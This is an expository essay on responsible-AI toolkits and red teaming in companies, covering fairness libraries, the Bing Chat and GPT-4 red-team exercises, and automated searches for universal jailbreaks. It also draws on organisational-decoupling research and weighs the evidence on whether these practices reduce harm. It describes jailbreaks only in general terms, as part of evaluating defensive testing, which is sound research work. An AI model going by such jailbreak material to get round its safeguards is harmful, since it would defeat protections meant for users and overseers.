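# Responsible-AI toolkits and red teaming inside companies, and the evidence on whether they change outcomes

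## Toolkits, red teaming and what it would mean for them to work

Companies use responsible-AI toolkits and red teaming to find and reduce the harm their artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do. A toolkit is a set of code, checklists, worksheets, guides or templates that helps people find and address ethical problems in an AI system. It is meant to influence how developers work. Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary or a difficult user would, to learn how it can be made to fail before users run into the problems.

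Responsible-AI toolkits and red teaming are now common in companies. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies and concluded that toolkits and guidelines have come into wider use. Wide use does not show whether these practices change the products or benefit the people who deal with them.

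### A fairness library and a chatbot red team

Fairlearn is a free Python library that helps developers check whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a page of its user guide, sets out four steps: identify the type of harm, identify the groups it might affect, measure the harm, and compare the results across groups. For a model that screens job applications, the guide suggests the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified candidates the model screens out. The developer supplies three lists (whether each candidate was qualified, what the model predicted, and which group the candidate belongs to), and the library calculates the rate for each group.

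The guide includes a toy data set of 18 cases in three groups, a, b and c. If the cases are job applicants, the model selects half of group b and half of group c, but it rejects two of the five qualified candidates in group b and three of the five in group c, so the false negative rates are 40% and 60%. A developer who compared only selection rates would miss this difference. The gap is only one person, so the guide recommends printing the group sizes next to the rates. It also recommends first establishing what "qualified" measures, because developers whose label only records whom managers used to hire would be treating the managers' prejudices as the truth.

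When a developer finds a gap between groups, the library offers several ways to narrow it. One alters the input data, another trains the model under a fairness constraint, and a third leaves the model unchanged but sets a different cut-off score for each group. The library's maintainers say that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, and that the right response to an assessment may sometimes be to argue against deploying the system (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023, *Fairlearn*).

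Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model, is an early example of red teaming applied to a chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a collection of cases from the industry body's member companies, describes two rounds. In the first, more than 20 specialists in fields including law, policy, security and engineering probed the raw model, without Microsoft's safeguards, to see what could go wrong. In the second, more than 50 specialists attacked the chatbot itself with its safeguards in place. Each week they picked priority features and risks, tried to produce failures, and took their written results to the teams responsible for measuring and reducing the risks. They found new risks beyond those listed in the first round.

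The Forum's account comes from Microsoft itself and doesn't include how many failures the team found or how many the company fixed before launch. OpenAI's entry in the same collection gives a little more detail about the result. After 41 outside experts tested GPT-4, OpenAI reduced the risk in many of the areas they identified, but some risks remained.

Companies also automate red teaming. A language model writes the test inputs, and a classifier or another model judges the replies of the model under test. Google DeepMind tried this early on with its Gopher model, and the scale has grown greatly since. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of AI-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

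### Where the two practices came from

Toolkits grew out of frustration with the AI ethics principles that companies and public bodies had published. An engineer cannot work out what to do from a commitment to fairness alone. Researchers' mathematical definitions of fairness were precise enough, but applying them took considerable expertise. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, place toolkits between the principles and the mathematical definitions.

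Deng and colleagues date most technology companies' active engagement with responsible AI to 2018. Microsoft started Fairlearn in May of that year, and the project moved to independent governance in 2021. IBM researchers also released a fairness toolkit in 2018. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) wanted to help move fairness algorithms from research into industrial settings, and named mortgage lending, hiring and prison sentencing as areas of concern. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that their package includes more than 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it.

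Red teaming is much older, and accounts differ slightly on where the colour comes from. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military, whose presumed enemy in the Cold War was the Soviet Union. The practice took its American form in Cold War simulations, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government. Analysts there were already asking how closely a game resembles the real thing. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, compared decisions made in crisis games with those made in actual crises.

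The US National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems to find weaknesses to fix. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the term spread to language models. A red team may still try to break into a system, but it now also tries to provoke hateful, biased or false replies before a user does. Majumdar and colleagues regret that AI companies mostly test models they have already built, whereas military red teams questioned plans before anyone carried them out.

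### The chain from adoption to outcome

An outcome is a change in the released product or in what happens to the people it affects. A completed checklist, a better-informed engineer or a new review meeting is not an outcome, though any of these may lead to one. For a toolkit or a red team to produce an outcome, six things have to happen in turn:

1. The company adopts the practice.
2. People use it correctly. In the hiring case, they choose the groups and the type of error that matter.
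3. It turns up a real problem, and not a fluke of small numbers or an artefact of a bad label.
4. News of the problem reaches someone with the authority to act, such as a manager who can delay a release.
5. That person acts: the team retrains the model, changes a cut-off, adds a safeguard or withdraws the product.
6. The fix holds in use, with new applicants or new users, and after the next update.

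*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022), an analysis of 27 toolkits, starts from the premise that creating toolkits is not enough, because organisations must also adopt and use them. Berman and colleagues point out that an engineer may find it easy to measure a model's fairness in a test session but hard, back at work, to get the team to act on the result. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is merely "performative" unless companies track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has not introduced new problems.

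OpenAI describes a loop of this kind. For GPT-5.6, it committed to reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model GPT-6 Astra, adds regression testing, in which the company tries the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model. This is direct evidence on the sixth link, but only for attacks already found and only inside the company's own tests.

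Long chains lose a lot along the way. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A hundred problems exist in products whose makers have already adopted a toolkit and use it correctly, so four links remain. The toolkit turns up a problem with probability 0.8. A problem that it turns up reaches someone with authority with probability 0.6, that person orders a fix with probability 0.5, and the fix holds with probability 0.5. Of the hundred problems, 80 come to light, 48 reach a decision-maker, 24 get a fix and 12 stay fixed:

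0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

In this example, 88 of the 100 problems remain even though no single step looks disastrous. Improving some steps would help more than improving others. A perfect detector would raise the first probability from 0.8 to 1, but the number of problems resolved would rise only from 12 to 15. If every fix held, that number would double to 24. If a team had two independent chances to persuade its manager, each with a 0.5 probability of success, it would succeed three times in four, and the number resolved would rise to 18.

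The multiplication is exact only if each figure is the chance of success given that all the earlier links held. Multiplying a detection rate from a laboratory study by a repair rate from a different company produces a guess. The most serious problems may well be both the easiest to find and the most likely to be fixed, and an average over all problems would then be too low for those problems and too high for the rest.

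### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

Berman and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean when they say that a toolkit "works". One of their examples, a form for documenting data sets, can illustrate all three. The people who compile a data set fill in the form to record what the data contain. Other developers read it before they train a model, and so avoid data that do not suit their purpose.

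Usability is how easily the intended users can work with a tool. To test the form's usability, researchers would watch data scientists fill it in and note where they get stuck. Efficacy is whether an intervention produces the desired result under ideal conditions, usually in a laboratory. To test it, researchers might give the completed form to some developers but not others, set them all the same exercise, and count how many in each group choose a suitable data set. Effectiveness is whether the intervention produces the desired result in a real setting. The form would be effective if it reduced the misuse of data in a company, where developers have deadlines and may have no better data set.

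A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the next. The form could be pleasant to fill in but useless to the people who read it. It could help every developer in a lab study and then go unread inside a company. Medicine has long had this second problem, and *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* uses the term "implementation gap" for the health benefit lost between a controlled trial and routine care. The same distinction applies to red teaming. A red team that reliably makes a target model fail in testing has shown efficacy at finding failures. It is effective if the released product then does less harm than it would have done without the team's work.

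Berman and colleagues count changes in development practice, as well as changes in the finished system, as possible effects of a tool. The form is effective by that standard once developers stop misusing data. A stricter standard based on outcomes would also require evidence that the resulting models treat people better.

### What a causal claim needs

Showing that a toolkit caused an improvement requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. If the company in the illustration would have made 5 lasting fixes through its ordinary quality checks alone, the toolkit accounts for 7 of the 12. If those checks would have produced 12, the toolkit had no effect, even if staff put a lot of work into using it.

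Researchers cannot observe the same company with and without a toolkit at the same time, so they need a comparison group. Random assignment gives the cleanest comparison. As *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy Practice* explains, randomisation aims to produce two similar groups, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the treatment that only one group received. Where they cannot randomise, they can compare the change over time in teams that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in teams that did not. Simply comparing adopters with non-adopters is much weaker, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt toolkits and might have built better products anyway. Carefulness is then a confounder, a factor that affects the result and is also associated with use of the tool.

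Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin by writing down a theory of change, the sequence of causal steps that leads from using a tool to achieving its goal. For the data-set form, the theory is that developers will use the data only for suitable tasks if the compilers record the relevant facts and the developers read them before choosing a data set. Evaluators can then test each condition and identify its confounders, such as the expertise of the person filling in the form.

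A laboratory experiment with random assignment gives good grounds for saying that the form caused the difference (internal validity) but weaker grounds for expecting the same result in a working company (external validity). A long study across several companies is weaker on the first and stronger on the second. Recruiting volunteers who already care about ethics more than most developers do will make the tool look better than it is.

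Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different links of the chain:

| Kind of evidence | Links it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of what toolkits contain | What correct use would require | Whether anyone uses them that way |
| Controlled experiments with developers | Correct use and finding problems, under set conditions | Whether anyone with authority acts on a finding |
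| Red-team tests of models | Finding problems; with retests, whether a fix stops known attacks | How often real users meet the failure |
| Interviews and surveys | Adoption, obstacles to use, and who hears of a finding | Whether the product would have differed without the practice |
| Case histories of products | The path from a finding to a fix and its fate after release | How typical the case is |
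| Public records | Adoption and disclosure across many companies | Whether the documents match what the companies did |

Researchers have studied some of these rows more than others. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and two ran controlled experiments. The review covered only studies of practitioners, so it excludes tests on the models themselves. But the evidence about what happens among the people who build AI consists overwhelmingly of their own accounts.

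## Why an organisation may adopt a safeguard without changing its products

A company may adopt a toolkit or set up a red team because customers, regulators and its own staff expect responsible companies to have one. If the practice has little or no effect on the company's decisions, it is cosmetic compliance. Critics of the technology industry call this ethics washing, or security theatre when the practice is testing. This criticism draws on sociological research that began in the 1970s, much of which assumes no dishonesty.

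### Adoption for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, wanted to explain why formal structures (offices, policies, programmes, written procedures) had spread so widely when researchers kept finding that they had little to do with people's daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that many of these structures spread because people come to see them as what a proper organisation has, and not, as was usually thought, because they coordinate work efficiently. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, which brings funding and protection from blame, whether or not the structures work.

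One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which helps protect a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Another is the economic analysis that nobody reads or believes. It reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can point to it as proof that they were careful. A red-team report could serve a company in the same way after its chatbot harms someone.

Organisations also have a reason to keep such structures separate from the work. General rules often fit particular cases badly, as when a required curriculum doesn't suit the pupils. Following the rule exactly makes the work worse, but an organisation that openly drops it loses legitimacy. Many organisations therefore keep the rule on paper and let staff work as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers then avoid information that would expose the gap. A hospital's managers, for example,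 may pay attention to how many patients it treats and ignore how many it cures.

Outsiders often accept practices that an organisation has adopted only for show. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees take its credentials at face value because inspecting it closely would be disruptive for them too. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* adds that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show.

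Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory but did not test it. A later study of share buybacks gives firmer evidence that decoupling happens. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and one way to do so was to adopt a share buyback programme. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed these programmes over six years and found that some companies carried them out while others left them largely symbolic. Decoupling is unusually easy to detect in buybacks because researchers can compare the plan with the money spent, whereas a promise to "red team" a model usually includes no figure to check.

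### The two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy faithfully, but doing so does not produce the intended result.

Suppose a company's policy requires a fairness assessment before it releases any hiring model. If a team short of time copies the answers from its last assessment, its practice departs from the policy. Means–ends decoupling occurs when the team follows the policy but does not achieve its purpose. For example, the team might do everything the policy requires, complete the assessment honestly and close the gaps between groups, but rely on managers' past hiring choices to define who is qualified. Candidates whom the managers would have rejected unfairly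 would then be no better off.

Red teaming can also fail in both ways. A company has a gap between policy and practice if it announces adversarial testing for every release but tests only its main models, not updates. A company that tests every release and fixes every failure found can still have a gap between means and ends if its testers use only short exchanges in English and most of the harm arises in long conversations or in other languages.

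If a red team finds a serious problem and managers release the product anyway, the company has broken its policy if it promised to test and repair. If it promised only to test, it has kept its policy, and the failure is one of means and ends, because the testing was done but the problem remained. A company can therefore avoid the charge of breaking its policy by promising very little.

Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is now the more common and more consequential kind, because demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies require. They expect it to make internal structures more complicated, keep the organisation reforming itself, and divert resources from its main goals. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, apply the argument to AI and warn that companies may put their red-teaming effort into following procedure instead of finding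 and fixing real risks.

Stricter enforcement works well for the first gap but poorly for the second. An auditor can check that a team answered every question on a checklist, but if the checklist leaves out the main risk, the audit only makes the team spend more time on the wrong questions. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate social responsibility needs to move from whether companies carry out such activities to how the activities affect society and the environment.

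### When courts accept the symbol

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, used US employment law to study what happens when outsiders start to treat a symbol of compliance as compliance itself. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes the sequence that Edelman found. Because the law was vague, personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what it required, and they treated it largely as a risk of lawsuits. They created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and diversity offices, which spread from company to company. Employers then pointed to these structures when employees complained. Judges first mentioned the structures, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually sometimes took their mere existence as proof that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman called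 this process legal endogeneity because the organisations that a law is meant to control end up deciding what it means.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred from a structure that there was no discrimination, without examining whether the structure worked. In the trial courts, deference rose from 20–30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

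Employees were also less likely to win when judges deferred to their employers' structures. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed 989 of the opinions and controlled for the type of case, the court and the year. The odds that the employee won at least in part were about two thirds lower for each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it. This was almost as large as the drop of about 70% for each structure that a judge examined and found adequate.

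Krieger and colleagues found that the association held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and that it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favour employees more. Both results make it less likely that conservative judges were simply looking for an excuse to rule for the employer. However, the researchers concede that written opinions cannot rule out the possibility that judges decide for the employer on other grounds and cite the structure afterwards.

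Their review of earlier research also shows that some such structures are effective. Hiring and promotion plans raised the number of women and minority managers when they set goals and timetables that someone could check and that the employer had to answer for. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did little.

AI companies may benefit from the same deference. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Whether a company took enough care with a model is also hard to observe from outside, so judges could easily treat the existence of a red team as evidence that it did.

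### The precedent of corporate privacy

Privacy is the closest precedent, because technology companies responded to privacy law with much the same tools: checklists, templates, impact reviews and specialist staff. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and software vendors and concluded that symbols of compliance were often replacing privacy protection. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

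In one of Waldman's cases, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required Google to have an outside expert assess its privacy programme every two years after a 2011 settlement. An assessment is weaker than an audit, in which the auditor gathers evidence independently. In the first report, the assessor stated that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. Waldman read the redacted public copy, which contained little evidence beyond Google's own statements, though the full report may have contained more.

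Waldman's *Industry Unbound*, based on nearly four years of fieldwork, describes many privacy staff as sincere. But their managers moved budgets away from privacy, isolated privacy departments from the rest of the company and required approval before researchers could publish. Under those conditions, the staff produced paperwork that rarely changed a design. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) concluded from 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies in other industries that companies under identical pressure developed a gap between policy and practice in different ways. Some created it on purpose, while in others it emerged from local decisions that nobody had coordinated.

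Waldman's interviews cannot show how common empty programmes are, and Waldman accepts that many companies take theirs seriously. The parallel with AI is also imperfect. Many technology companies earn money from collecting personal data, so a privacy team that succeeds may cut revenue, whereas stopping a chatbot from inventing facts improves the product. Gillespie and colleagues point out that business customers want reliable chatbots and that the first company to provide them could capture the market. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to take some findings seriously, but that reason is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as applicants rejected by an employer's hiring model.

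### Conditions that favour decoupling

Decoupling is easier when results are hard to measure. Meyer and Rowan compare cars with schools: a buyer can inspect a car, but nobody can easily show that a high-school graduate is defective. A chatbot falls between the two, because users can spot a bad answer but can't see how often a rare and serious failure occurs across millions of conversations. Companies can report effort instead. OpenAI's chip-time figure for GPT-5.6 shows a large investment but doesn't measure how much harm the search prevented. Test scores are more relevant, although, as Ren and colleagues note, they can change considerably with prompt wording and the test setting.

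Launch dates make the problem worse. A delay sets the product team back immediately, whereas the harm it might prevent is uncertain, comes later and usually falls on somebody else. A manager who always gives more weight to the definite setback will rarely delay a launch, even if they care about safety.

Testers need the authority to insist on product changes, and they often lack it. Krieger and colleagues cite research on employers that created equal-opportunity offices without giving them power to change how the company treated people. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, identify the same weakness among AI ethics staff, who have to persuade product teams they do not control.

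Disclosure could make up for some of this, since outsiders who knew about a serious finding could put pressure on the company. But publishing failures gives material to journalists, competitors and people who may sue, and a company can avoid that risk by not looking for failures. Gillespie and colleagues note that nondisclosure agreements may also stop employees from raising concerns in public. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it helps attackers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company acted.

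### Replies to the charge

A structure that a company adopts for show may come to have real effects, because it needs staff, and the people who take such jobs often believe in them. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence built up by ceremony is "in no way fraudulent", because it commits people to making things work behind the scenes. Ahlawat and colleagues describe how insiders add fairness questions to an existing privacy review, or present an ethical problem as a product defect. These methods change products, but mostly where ethics coincides with legal compliance or product quality. An empty policy can also give an employee something to cite when a manager ignores a problem.

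Heavy spending on a safeguard is weak evidence that it is more than decoration. Meyer and Rowan observed that ceremony can be expensive, as when a university hires a Nobel Prize winner for the prestige. Spending reliably distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only if the practice costs the careless ones more.

Suppose public trust is worth $10 million to each of two companies, one careful and one careless, and a red team costs either of them $4 million. If the public trusts any company with a red team, both will pay for one, so having one doesn't show which company is careful. Now suppose the public trusts only companies that also let their testers publish. The careful company has few embarrassing faults, so publication costs it another $2 million, for a total of $6 million. The careless company would lose another $9 million, for a total of $13 million, which is more than the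 trust is worth. Only the careful company will agree to publication, so the public can use that agreement to tell which company is careful.

Accusations of cosmetic compliance can also be unfair to people who tried and failed. A team may choose a poor fairness measure because nobody has a better one, or a red team may miss a failure that no one had imagined. The people harmed are no better off, but the remedy in these cases is better methods rather than the outside pressure needed when a company is pretending.

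### Predictions that separate the explanations

A practice adopted for show should leave different evidence from one adopted sincerely. The table lists what to expect if the company adopted the practice for show, if it was sincere but the practice does not work, and if the practice works.

| What to look for | For show | Sincere but ineffective | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious findings delay or change a launch | Almost never | Sometimes | Sometimes |
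| Testers can publish unfavourable results | Only with the company's approval | Often, perhaps after a fix | Often, perhaps after a fix |
| Budgets and staff follow the findings | No; money goes to reports and announcements | Yes | Yes |
| The practice survives when public attention fades | It shrinks | It continues | It continues |
| Harm falls, compared with similar products without the practice | No | No | Yes |

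The first four rows help identify a company that is pretending, but only the last row shows whether a sincere effort succeeded. A company that delays launches, publishes its results and funds its red team well may still be testing for the wrong things.

A single launch cannot settle whether a company takes testing seriously. It may go ahead on time because the team found nothing serious, or because it found the problem months earlier and fixed it. Launches are more informative when a serious problem was still open shortly before release. Suppose that a company which takes testing seriously delays 30% of such launches, and one which tests for show delays 2%. One on-time launch is then only weak evidence that testing is for show, since it happens 70% of the time at the first company and 98% at the second. Ten in a row are much stronger evidence because, if the launches are independent, the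 chance of that run is about 3% at the first company (0.7¹⁰) and 82% at the second (0.98¹⁰), a ratio of about 29. To apply this reasoning, outsiders would have to know which launches followed a serious finding, and companies have little incentive to tell them.

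## What toolkits ask people to do, and how they have been tested

Outsiders rarely learn what a company did about a problem it found, but most toolkits are public, so anyone can read their instructions for developers. Many toolkit makers have also published the tests they ran. Researchers have reviewed both the instructions and the tests.

### What toolkits contain

Toolkits range from software to decks of cards. The table gives an example of each main type.

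| Type | What the user does | Example and maker | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | Runs code on a model or its data | AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | Measures of bias, and sometimes an altered model |
| Documentation template | Records a model's purpose, performance and risks | Model Cards (Google) | A short summary for other people to read |
| Checklist | Works through a list of ethical questions | Deon (DrivenData) | A completed checklist |
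| Cards or exercises | Discusses prompts with colleagues | AI Ethics Cards (IDEO) | Concerns for the team to follow up |
| Consultation guide | Holds a session with people the system will affect | Community Jury (Microsoft) | Comments for the product team |
| Guide for outsiders | Questions officials and suppliers about a system | Algorithmic Equity Toolkit (the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and partners) | Information for a public campaign |

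Software libraries come closest to changing the product directly, because some include algorithms that alter a model or its data. A developer still has to choose to run them, and the team has to accept the result, which may be a less accurate model. The other types of toolkit produce documents or conversations, which change the product only if people act on them.

### A close reading of 27 toolkits

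Wong and colleagues studied how the makers of toolkits justify using them, who they expect to do the ethical work, and what they expect that work to consist of.

In May and June 2021, the researchers searched the web as a developer might, with phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" and "AI fairness toolkit", and followed up references in earlier research. They found 57 candidates and dropped 30, including toolkits for classrooms, those that offered information but no activities, and those that showed little sign of use. They could not measure use directly, so they judged it roughly from search rankings, lists that practitioners had compiled, and activity around open-source code. For variety, they also left out some toolkits that closely resembled others.

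Technology companies helped make 16 of the remaining 27 toolkits, universities six and non-profit organisations six. Some toolkits had several makers. Eleven included open-source code, seven included exercises and five included worksheets.

The researchers first recorded each toolkit's maker, audience, goal and references to the stages of building a model. Each of the three then read a third of the toolkits closely, looking for passages that answered four questions:

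- How does the toolkit describe values and ethics?
- What does it say about the users of AI systems and other people with a stake in them?
- What work would its advice require?
- What does it say about the organisation in which people would use it?

They put the passages on a shared online whiteboard, grouped similar ones and drew their themes from the groups. This method works well for finding what kinds of advice exist and what is missing, but another team might have grouped the passages differently. The researchers acknowledge that they already knew of gaps between what companies say and do about ethics, and that this led them to look for such gaps in the toolkits.

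### Reasons for using a toolkit

Some toolkits present ethics as a way to avoid harming people. Fairlearn, for example, describes unfairness "in terms of its impact on people". Others present ethics as a way to protect the organisation's finances or reputation. A few emphasise opportunity. The software company integrate.ai, in its guide for consumer businesses, recommends "incentivizing risk professionals to act for quick business wins".

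The reason matters because the problems that do the most harm to people may not be the ones that pose the most risk to the company. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects many qualified applicants who never find out why. The harm is large, but the risk to the company is small as long as nobody complains. A team that ranks problems by business risk could reasonably put this one near the bottom. Wong and colleagues accept that ethics staff can use the language of risk to get access to existing budgets and procedures, but they worry that ethical aims will then give way whenever they conflict with profit.

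Hardly any of the toolkits discuss ethical philosophy. Several instead cite human rights declarations or the law as their authority. Audit-AI, a software tool from the company Pymetrics, uses the same statistical tests for discrimination as US employment regulators. This gives developers a definite standard, but the toolkit does not address whether a definition of fairness from US employment law suits other uses or other countries.

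### Technical users and absent outsiders

Most of the toolkits are for people who build technology. Six list developers as their audience, six list data scientists and five list designers, while only one lists community groups. Those written for engineers present ethics as running tests and meeting specifications, and many plug into particular programming tools. A rejected job applicant, or even a recruiter at the engineers' own company, would struggle to use them.

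Many of these toolkits also tell users to consult a wide range of people, including those the system may harm, but give little guidance on how to find these people or work with them. Microsoft's Community Jury exercise advises teams to "bring on a neutral user researcher to ensure everyone is heard", but, as Wong and colleagues note, it does not explain what "neutral" means. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, which a Johns Hopkins University centre and its partners wrote for governments, recommends engagement that is "people-centered, partnerships-driven, and power-aware", but offers no method for becoming aware of power or taking it into account.

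In these instructions, outsiders mostly give information to the team or receive it from the team, and they do not get to change the design. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is an exception because it is for community groups, and gives them questions to ask policymakers and technology suppliers.

### From reflection to a changed product

A toolkit can help only if using it leads to a different decision. Wong and colleagues looked for accounts of how this would happen and found three. In some toolkits, an individual reflects and becomes more alert to ethical problems. In others, a team talks and agrees on a better design. A few rely on pressure from the public, the press or campaigners.

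The first two accounts assume that the people reflecting can act on their conclusions. The makers of Deon, a checklist for data scientists, want to remind "the developers that have influence over how data science gets done", but many developers have little such influence. IDEO proposes in its AI Ethics Cards that any team member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature seems wrong. A junior engineer might still keep quiet, especially if everyone else wants to launch. Only one of the 27 toolkits, the Design Ethically Toolkit, included resources for workplace organising, which could give employees more power to insist on a change.

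Wong and colleagues also criticise "solutionism", the belief that the right tool or procedure can solve an ethical problem. Their clearest example is Aequitas, a fairness library from the University of Chicago, which rates a model as fair if it passes all its fairness measures. A hiring model trained on biased labels could pass them all and still be unfair. IBM is more careful, and states in the documentation for AI Fairness 360 that the toolkit's measures do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations.

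These criticisms may be too demanding. Instructions for measuring bias need not explain how to win an argument with a manager, and a company may have a review board that deals with such conflicts. The missing advice doesn't show that companies ignore what their developers find, but it does mean that each company has to work out for itself how to act on those findings. A large company with specialist ethics staff may manage this, but a small one that downloads a free toolkit probably has nobody assigned to do it.

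### What the review recommends

Wong and colleagues make three recommendations. Toolkits should support the non-technical side of the work, for instance with social science methods for learning how people experience a system. They should help specialists and non-specialists understand each other, for instance by explaining fairness measures in terms an advocacy group could use. And they should treat ethics as a task for groups acting together. Suggestions for this include exercises for mapping who holds power in an organisation, help with asking leaders for time and money, professional networks, and support for unions and walkouts.

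Some makers have already started doing this. After the analysis, Fairlearn added guidance on social science concepts to its user guide, including how to judge whether a measurement captures what it is meant to.

The researchers did not test the recommendations, so the study provides no evidence that a toolkit with advice on organising would lead to better products. The sample is small, covers only English-language toolkits and leans towards those from companies and universities. Most importantly, the researchers read documents and did not watch anyone use them. Developers may ignore good instructions, or make up for poor ones by consulting people the toolkit never mentions.

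### How toolkit makers test their work

Berman and colleagues asked whether anyone had checked that such tools work. They identified 243 tools between October and December 2022 and excluded 98, including tools that were no longer available, single mathematical techniques and broad statements of principle. They chose 27 of the remaining 145, aiming for a range of types, makers and stages of development, and analysed 37 publications about them. They found no evidence of use for seven of the 27.

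Most of the tests were small and qualitative. Nine publications reported workshops, and others used interviews or asked participants to think aloud as they worked. Seven gave a worked example, and in three, the tool's makers described their own experience using it. The tests typically examined whether people could use the tool as its designers intended.

Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two referred to "initial effectiveness", one after a classroom trial and the other after a series of pilot workshops. A third credited a workshop guide with social impact because it helped people explore ethical considerations. The fourth observed that measures of user experience capture only part of what makes a project succeed. As Berman and colleagues describe them, none of the four followed a tool through to a released product.

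Many of the publications called their tests "realistic" or "real world", usually because the participants or the task resembled real ones in some respect. The tasks often used public data sets, such as 1994 US census records or criminal records used to predict reoffending. Four publications recruited participants only from the large technology company where the researchers worked, and four relied largely on computer science students. In one study, participants played a team's decision-maker and reviewed an analysis from a fictional colleague. This is a sensible way to learn how people interpret an analysis, but it leaves out the disagreements and deadlines that determine what a real team does with it.

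*Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), published after that search, reports a typical test of this kind. The study tested one toolkit from Nokia and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in four online workshops, each lasting two and a half hours. The 17 participants were early-career AI researchers, all but one of them students. Examples and open-ended questions helped them understand the values at stake and think about how to build those values into AI systems. This finding is useful to toolkit designers, but the participants had no product to ship and no manager to persuade. Two of the four researchers who ran the study worked at Nokia, although the team removed the makers' names from the Nokia toolkit before the workshops.

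### Why an easy tool may change nothing

Usability tests are worth doing because they can keep a company from relying on a tool that people cannot use. In one study that Berman and colleagues reviewed, almost half the participants could not correctly explain what a model had done when they had only the tool to help them.

But the qualities that make a tool easy to use can work against its purpose. Designers often promise that their tool will fit into existing work, with little new code and almost no training. If the existing way of working is the problem, a tool that fits into it won't fix the problem. For example, a team that never speaks to the people its product affects can add an automated fairness test without starting to consult them.

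Making a tool easier to use can also lead people to think less. One publication compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saved time but might leave users understanding less because they explored less. Another warned that people may trust a convenient tool too much.

Participants in a usability study would probably prefer a fairness tool that checks the hiring model in a minute and displays a green tick over one that takes an afternoon and requires the team to write down what "qualified" means and where the label came from. But the slower tool is more likely to reveal that the label records managers' past prejudices.

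Most tests also involved one person at a time, so they could not show whether coworkers and managers would cooperate. Berman and colleagues suspect that a tool's makers often blame its design when people misuse it, although the cause may be poor training or too little support from coworkers.

### Borrowing standards from education and medicine

Schools and hospitals face a similar problem, since a teaching method or treatment that works in one place may fail in another. Berman and colleagues propose learning from how methods are tested in education and medicine. Their main model is the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to judge studies of teaching methods against common standards. A school considering a new curriculum can consult it to see how good the evidence is.

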